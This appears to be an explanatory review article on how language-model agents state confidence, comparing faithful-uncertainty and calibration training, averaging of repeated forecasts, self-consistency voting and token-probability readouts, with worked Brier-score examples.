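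The example agent would likewise say "It is likely that the answer is A" in 70% of runs at temperature 1 and "It is unlikely that the answer is B" in the rest. Both sentences are faithful, but an agent that can tell that B is unlikely could have answered A. Training it to describe unlikely answers accurately therefore seems worse than training it to give them less often.

Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't stop a model from being confidently wrong. The method also ties the model's hedges to the spread of its answers at the time they sampled the training data, so the hedges would be out of date if later training changed that spread.

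### Training for correct confidence

Other methods train a model to state the chance that its answer is right. Damani and colleagues, as Sarfati and colleagues describe their method, add a penalty for inaccurate confidence to the usual reward for a right answer. In its simplest form, the reward for an answer with stated confidence c is

Y − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is called the Brier score. Suppose the example agent answers A. Its expected reward is 0.49 if it says 70%, and only 0.40 if it says 100%. If it answers B and says 30%, it can expect just 0.09. So the best policy is to answer A every time and say "70% sure".

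That policy's stated confidence matches how often A is right, but it is underconfident by the standard of faithful uncertainty. The agent now answers A on every run, so its confidence measured by resampling is 1, and saying "70% sure" scores 0.7. Saying "It's A" without a hedge would score 1, even though it would be wrong 30% of the time. The two kinds of training can therefore push the same model's stated confidence in opposite directions.

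Liu and colleagues report that the two goals conflict in practice. Two methods designed to make confidence match accuracy cut GPT-4o mini's cMFG from 0.57 to 0.21 and 0.13 on the set of obscure questions. These figures are hard to interpret. If a model's answers filled all ten confidence bands, even the worst possible choice of words would score 0.25, so the lower scores suggest that some bands were empty. Gani and colleagues identify empty bands as a weakness of the measure.

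Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, use the spread of answers as evidence of correctness instead of as the thing to report. They

1. sample several answers to each question at temperature 1 and compute an entropy from how different their meanings are,
2. fit a curve that converts this entropy into the probability that the model's answer at temperature 0.1 is wrong, using questions with known answers, and
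3. train the model to state that probability, with a reward that falls as its number moves away from the target.

They used the method to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on trivia and search questions, then also tested it on grade-school mathematics. As a baseline, they trained the same model with a Brier reward based only on whether each answer was right.

| Version | Calibration error, factual questions | AUROC, factual questions | Calibration error, mathematics |
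|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.0% | 0.52 | 32.2% |
| Before training, reasoning first | 34.2% | 0.66 | 22.3% |
| Brier reward | 15.7% | 0.83 | 33.3% |
| Entropy-based reward | 7.2% | 0.82 | 3.2% |

The entropy-based reward gave much better calibrated numbers, while the Brier reward was about as good at separating right from wrong answers. One likely reason is that a right-or-wrong label gives only one bit of information per question, whereas the spread of several answers shows how consistently the model answers it. But Jenane and colleagues trained only one small model, and their Brier reward is their own adaptation of Damani and colleagues' method, so it may understate how well that method can work.

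The conversion in step 2 deals with both objections to faithful uncertainty. Sampling the answers at a different temperature would change the entropies, but it would also change the fitted curve. A repeated error also no longer gets full confidence. If 10% of the answers with no spread turn out to be wrong, the model learns to report a 10% chance of error on all of them, though the conversion doesn't identify which of them are wrong.

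These benefits depend on the temperature at which the model will run. Jenane and colleagues measured correctness at temperature 0.1, so the right target for the example agent would be a 30% chance of error. If a company then deployed the agent at temperature 1, its answers would be wrong 42% of the time. The training prompt shows the model the particular answer it gave, and the model could use that answer to avoid this problem, saying 30% for A and 70% for B. But the reward doesn't train the model to do this, because the target depends only on the spread of answers to the question.

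### What do listeners take "70% sure" to mean?

The evidence about how people interpret a model's stated confidence is indirect. Yona and colleagues checked their decisiveness scores using a survey in which people gave probabilities for phrases such as "highly likely". Eikema and colleagues took their training phrases from a review of similar studies. These surveys show roughly how strong a claim people hear in a phrase, but not whether they think a model's "70% sure" is about the truth of the answer or about what the model would say on another run.

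However, decisiveness already ties stated confidence to truth, because it is defined as the probability that a reader would give to the claim being *true*. The faithfulness score compares this probability with how often the model repeats the claim. If the score is perfect, a reader who trusts the model's words will give each claim a probability of being true equal to the probability that the model repeats it.

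Suppose the example agent runs at T = 0.5 and accurately reports its sampling probability by saying "I'm 84% sure it's A". A user who takes this as the probability that A is right would pay up to 84 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is, but the ticket is worth only 70 cents. Under greedy decoding, the agent would say it was certain, and the user would pay up to a dollar for the same ticket.

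People surely treat statements of confidence as claims about the world. Someone who asks a pharmacist whether two drugs are safe together, and hears "I'm 70% sure", wants to know about the drugs, not what the pharmacist would say tomorrow. Yona, Geva and Matias use a similar comparison, with a doctor who distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis. But a doctor's hypothesis is also a claim about the patient. A patient would be alarmed to learn that the doctor's "I'm certain" meant only that the doctor always gives that diagnosis.

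A single number may also leave out the reason for the uncertainty. Yona, Geva and Matias want models to distinguish "It depends on what you meant" from "I do not recall", since the user can resolve the first by rephrasing the question. They follow the usual practice of calling ambiguity aleatoric and missing knowledge epistemic, while the 2024 paper reverses these labels.

Researchers at AI companies have linked both targets to honesty. Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, use "honesty" as an umbrella term that includes truthfulness, calibration and self-knowledge. They describe P(True) as a question about the world and P(IK) as a question about the model. Yona, Geva and Matias, two of whom work at Google, call faithful uncertainty a form of honesty because it represents the model's own state accurately. Both are research papers, not product rules, and neither covers what a developer should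 do with an agent that is 70% sure of A and will say A every time.

In that case, the agent could report both facts: "I'd give you the same answer if you asked again, but there's a 30% chance it's wrong."

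## Should an agent average out its own randomness before reporting?

When an agent reports that it is 70% sure, that number is usually sampled too. It might say 60% or 80% on another run with the same question and the same knowledge. This variation makes its reports less accurate on average, and taking the mean of several reports removes most of the variation. But if the reports differ because the agent noticed something in some runs that it missed in others, the mean loses that information.

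### What noise adds to the Brier score

Forecasters often grade a stated probability r by its Brier score,

(r − y)²

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose an event has a 0.7 chance of happening, given everything the agent knows. An agent that always reports 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, which averages 0.21. Now suppose that its reports vary with the seed. Writing r̄ for the average report, we can split the error r − y into (r − r̄) + (r̄ − y) and square it. The seed is independent of the outcome, so the cross term averages to zero, which leaves

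E[(r − y)²] = E[(r̄ − y)²] + Var(r)

If the reports average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1, their variance is 0.01 and the expected score is 0.22. Averaging ten independent reports divides the variance by ten, so the score improves to 0.211. If the reports instead averaged 0.6, the first term would be 0.22, and averaging would not remove the extra 0.01.

Greedy decoding also removes the variance, but it gives the most probable report, which may be far from the average. Suppose the agent reports 85% with probability 0.4, 65% with probability 0.3, and 55% with probability 0.3. Sampled reports average 70% and have an expected score of about 0.227. Greedy decoding always gives 85% and has an expected score of about 0.233, which is worse.

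### Repeated forecasts by language models

Forecasting systems built on language models now routinely average their runs. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tests this on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) does so with GPT-5.1 on newer questions, and *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares single forecasts with the median of five on 965 questions. The papers use different questions, so results are comparable only within each row.

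| Source | Brier score, one run | Brier score, combined runs |
|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues | 0.118 | 0.114 (mean of ten) |
| Yuan and colleagues | 0.152 | 0.142 (ten runs) |
| *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* | 0.166 | 0.161 (median of five) |

If the ten-run figures are plain averages of independent reports, the formula implies that single forecasts had a standard deviation of about 0.07 in the first row and just over 0.1 in the second. On a larger set of prediction-market questions, Alur and colleagues found that most of the gain came from the first five runs. This is expected, because averaging five reports removes 80% of the variance.

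Some systems have little noise to remove. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) describes a study that collected three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96% of the variance in the forecasts came from differences between survey responses, and the other 4% came from differences between repeated forecasts for the same response.

Changing how an agent tracks evidence can also make its forecasts vary less between runs, before any averaging. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) had forecasting agents keep a running summary of the evidence along with a probability. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard deviation between runs on market questions fell from 0.094 to 0.030, and its forecasts became more accurate. GPT-5.4's forecasts varied slightly more between runs and became no more accurate.

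Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors. Alur and colleagues found that their forecaster hedged too much, so they pushed its averaged forecasts away from 50%, turning 60% into about 67%, for example. This lowered the Brier score from 0.114 to 0.108, a bigger improvement than averaging had given. But a similar correction made Yuan and colleagues' forecasts slightly worse, so a developer has to check which way a system errs.

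### Averaging guesses, in people and models

A related formula holds for any set of guesses, independent or not. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use it to explain why combining forecasts helps:

(average guess − truth)² = average of (guess − truth)² − average of (guess − average guess)²

The average report's squared error is never higher than the average squared error of the individual reports, though the best single report may do better. For example, if three reports are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and the event happens, their squared errors average about 0.097, while the average report has a squared error of 0.09.

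Vul and Pashler found in 2008 that the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess. The average was bound to do better than the two guesses' typical error, but it could still have done worse than the first guess, which tends to be the better of the two. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014), asking 471 students questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. The mean squared error was 589 for first guesses, 615 for second guesses and 541 for the average of the two.

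An error of 541 still means being off by about 23 percentage points, so most of the error was not noise. The researchers also asked for a second guess that differed from the first, which probably added some of the variation. Vul and Pashler had found that waiting three weeks between guesses roughly doubled the gain over the first guess, from 47 to 95. In the new study, the delay made almost no difference (48 without it and 50 with it).

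People who know a task well may gain nothing from averaging their own guesses. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, Fiechter and Kornell (2021) had people estimate how many asterisks they had just seen. After 12 practice trials with feedback, each person's guesses varied so little that averaging them no longer helped, although averaging across people did help.

Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, found something similar when they asked language models 30 times for each of eight estimates. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of how many units of blood people donate each day were off by 17% on average, but their mean was off by only 1%. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to predict a company's share price from its history, its estimates clustered around $145, while the true figure was about $185. Those estimates were off by 22.6% on average, and so was their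 mean. Averaging reduces this kind of error, which isn't squared, only if the estimates fall on both sides of the truth.

A different model may have different knowledge, so adding one can do more than remove noise. Aitchison and colleagues looked for the best team of five forecasts on 113 questions. They allowed at most three forecasts per model, so a team needed at least two models, but the best team used four. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) reports that discussing a question helped mixed groups of models but not groups of copies of one model.

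### What a vote can and can't do

An agent can't average answers such as A and B, but it can sample several answers and give the most common one. Suppose its credences are calibrated at 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, and it draws answers with those probabilities. A single draw is right 58% of the time, the majority of three draws is right about 61% of the time, and the majority of a very large number of draws is right 70% of the time. More draws can't raise accuracy above 70%, because the random seed contains no information about which answer is true.

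*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) seems to contradict this by saying that voting approaches 100% accuracy if each draw has more than a 50% chance of being right. That is correct for a single question whose draws are mostly right. But among 100 questions like the one above, A is true on 70 and B on 30. With enough votes, the agent gets the 70 right and the 30 wrong.

Voting can do better if each sample is a fresh attempt to work something out. Suppose a model gets a long calculation right on 40% of its attempts and gives each of twelve wrong answers 5% of the time. The most common answer among many attempts is then almost certain to be right. The agent's information already implied that answer, and repeated attempts reveal it because no single mistake is as common as the right answer. If the model is instead guessing a name it never learned, more samples will only show which guess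 it favors. Runs can also gain outside information, for instance when each one searches the web and finds different pages.

Wang and colleagues introduced this kind of voting in 2022 and called it self-consistency. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the method raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on grade-school math with 40 samples per problem.

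Newer models leave less room for improvement. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested Gemini 2.5 models, using another model to pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 percentage points on factual questions, which is one question out of 250. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 98% to 99.6% on competition-style mathematics with 15 samples. Loo considers this gain too small to justify 15 times the computation, which is probably right for everyday use. But it removed four-fifths of the remaining errors, which could justify the extra computation when a mistake would be serious.

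Althoubi, who found that reasoning makes a model's errors more alike, also measured how this affects voting. On the same kind of mathematics problems, voting over eight samples added 1.1 points for models that reasoned and 3.5 for models that didn't. The reasoning models had fewer errors left to fix, so both gains were about a quarter of what was possible. Giving more weight to confident answers didn't reliably beat a plain vote in any of 280 combinations of weighting method, model and question set.

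### Reading the probabilities instead of sampling

Repeated sampling is sometimes unnecessary, because the software can report the probabilities behind the draw. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, Sun and Zhang (2025) asked GPT-4o to choose between two brands of diapers or neither, 1,000 times at each of 16 prices. They recorded each choice and the probabilities at the token that determined it, which they call the "model belief".

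At temperature 1, counting the model's choices and using its probabilities give the same average, but the probabilities vary much less from run to run. They still vary somewhat because a reply that begins "I would choose" may lead to slightly different probabilities from one that begins "Based on the information provided". To estimate within 10% how strongly price affected the model's choices, Sun and Zhang needed 93 runs per price when they counted choices and 5 when they used probabilities.

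"Belief" is a misleading name if it suggests a credence about the world. Sun and Zhang checked their estimates against the model's own choices, so they measured how likely the model was to pick a brand. That probability may not match a credence about some fact.

The method also suits short answers best. If a model reasons for a page and concludes A, the probability of A at the final token may be close to 1, even if half of its other runs would conclude B. The only way to see that variation is to run the reasoning again, so reading the probability saves almost nothing. Sun and Zhang add that some providers don't reveal the reasoning, and that it can be hard to tell which token determined the choice.

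### What averaging throws away

Murphy describes five runs of an agent forecasting whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The forecasts averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. One run gave 28% because it accounted for the site's use of fixed map images, which take a long time to update. The site didn't show the name in time, so the average had a Brier score of 0.32, compared with 0.08 for the 28% forecast.

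We know which run to prefer only because we know the outcome, and in other cases the dissenter will be wrong. But the disagreement was visible beforehand, and there was something specific to check. In its last step, the dissenting run changed its forecast from 65% to 28% without a new search, by putting together facts it had already found. So the spread showed that the agent's credence could still move a long way with more thought.

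An average can also be too cautious when runs find different evidence. Suppose an agent starts at 50%, and each of two runs finds an independent clue that would justify 70% on its own. Together the clues justify about 84%, but the average is still 70%. If both runs had found the same clue, 70% would be right. The agent can tell these cases apart by checking the reasoning behind each estimate, since both runs report 70% either way.

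Yuan and colleagues trained a model to correct forecasts on related questions together so that, for example, a candidate's chance of winning by 5 points never exceeded the chance of winning by 1 point. This improved the Brier score by 9.3% when the model could read the reasoning behind each forecast, but by only 2.7% when it couldn't. Averaging ten runs instead improved the score by 6.6%.

An agent that reads its runs can still judge them badly. When Alur and colleagues had a model weigh ten forecasts and produce its own, it gave too much weight to outliers and scored 0.117, worse than the plain mean's 0.114. A version that looked for disagreements, searched for facts to settle them and changed the forecast only when it was highly confident scored 0.1125, slightly better than the mean. However, Murphy found in early tests that a similar method did worse than the mean.

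### When to report the disagreement

Suppose the agent must choose between A and B, a right choice is worth $100, and its reports give A an average of 70%. If every run says 70% for the same reasons, choosing A is worth $70, and the runs give no sign that further thought would help. Now suppose that two-thirds of the runs say 90%, and the rest say 30% because they noticed a possible problem with A. If checking the problem would leave the agent at either 90% or 30%, it could choose A in the first case and B in the second. The choice would then be worth

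2/3 × $90 + 1/3 × $70 ≈ $83

on average, so the check is worth up to $13. If the runs had the same reasons and merely put different numbers on them, checking would leave the agent at 70% and gain nothing.

A user who has to act immediately needs only the average. The fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if A is true is 70 cents in both cases, and a range of "30% to 90%" might make the user think the price is lower. The agent should report the disagreement alongside the average when somebody still has time to investigate and the result could change the decision. A user who would choose A at any probability above 25%, for instance, would choose it at both 30% and 90%, so investigating would not change the decision.

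The agent should then give the reason for the disagreement as well as its size. For example, it could say, "About 70%, but a third of my attempts came out near 30% because this part may have been discontinued." Including the reason helps because the user can check it, and because the size depends partly on the sampling temperature.
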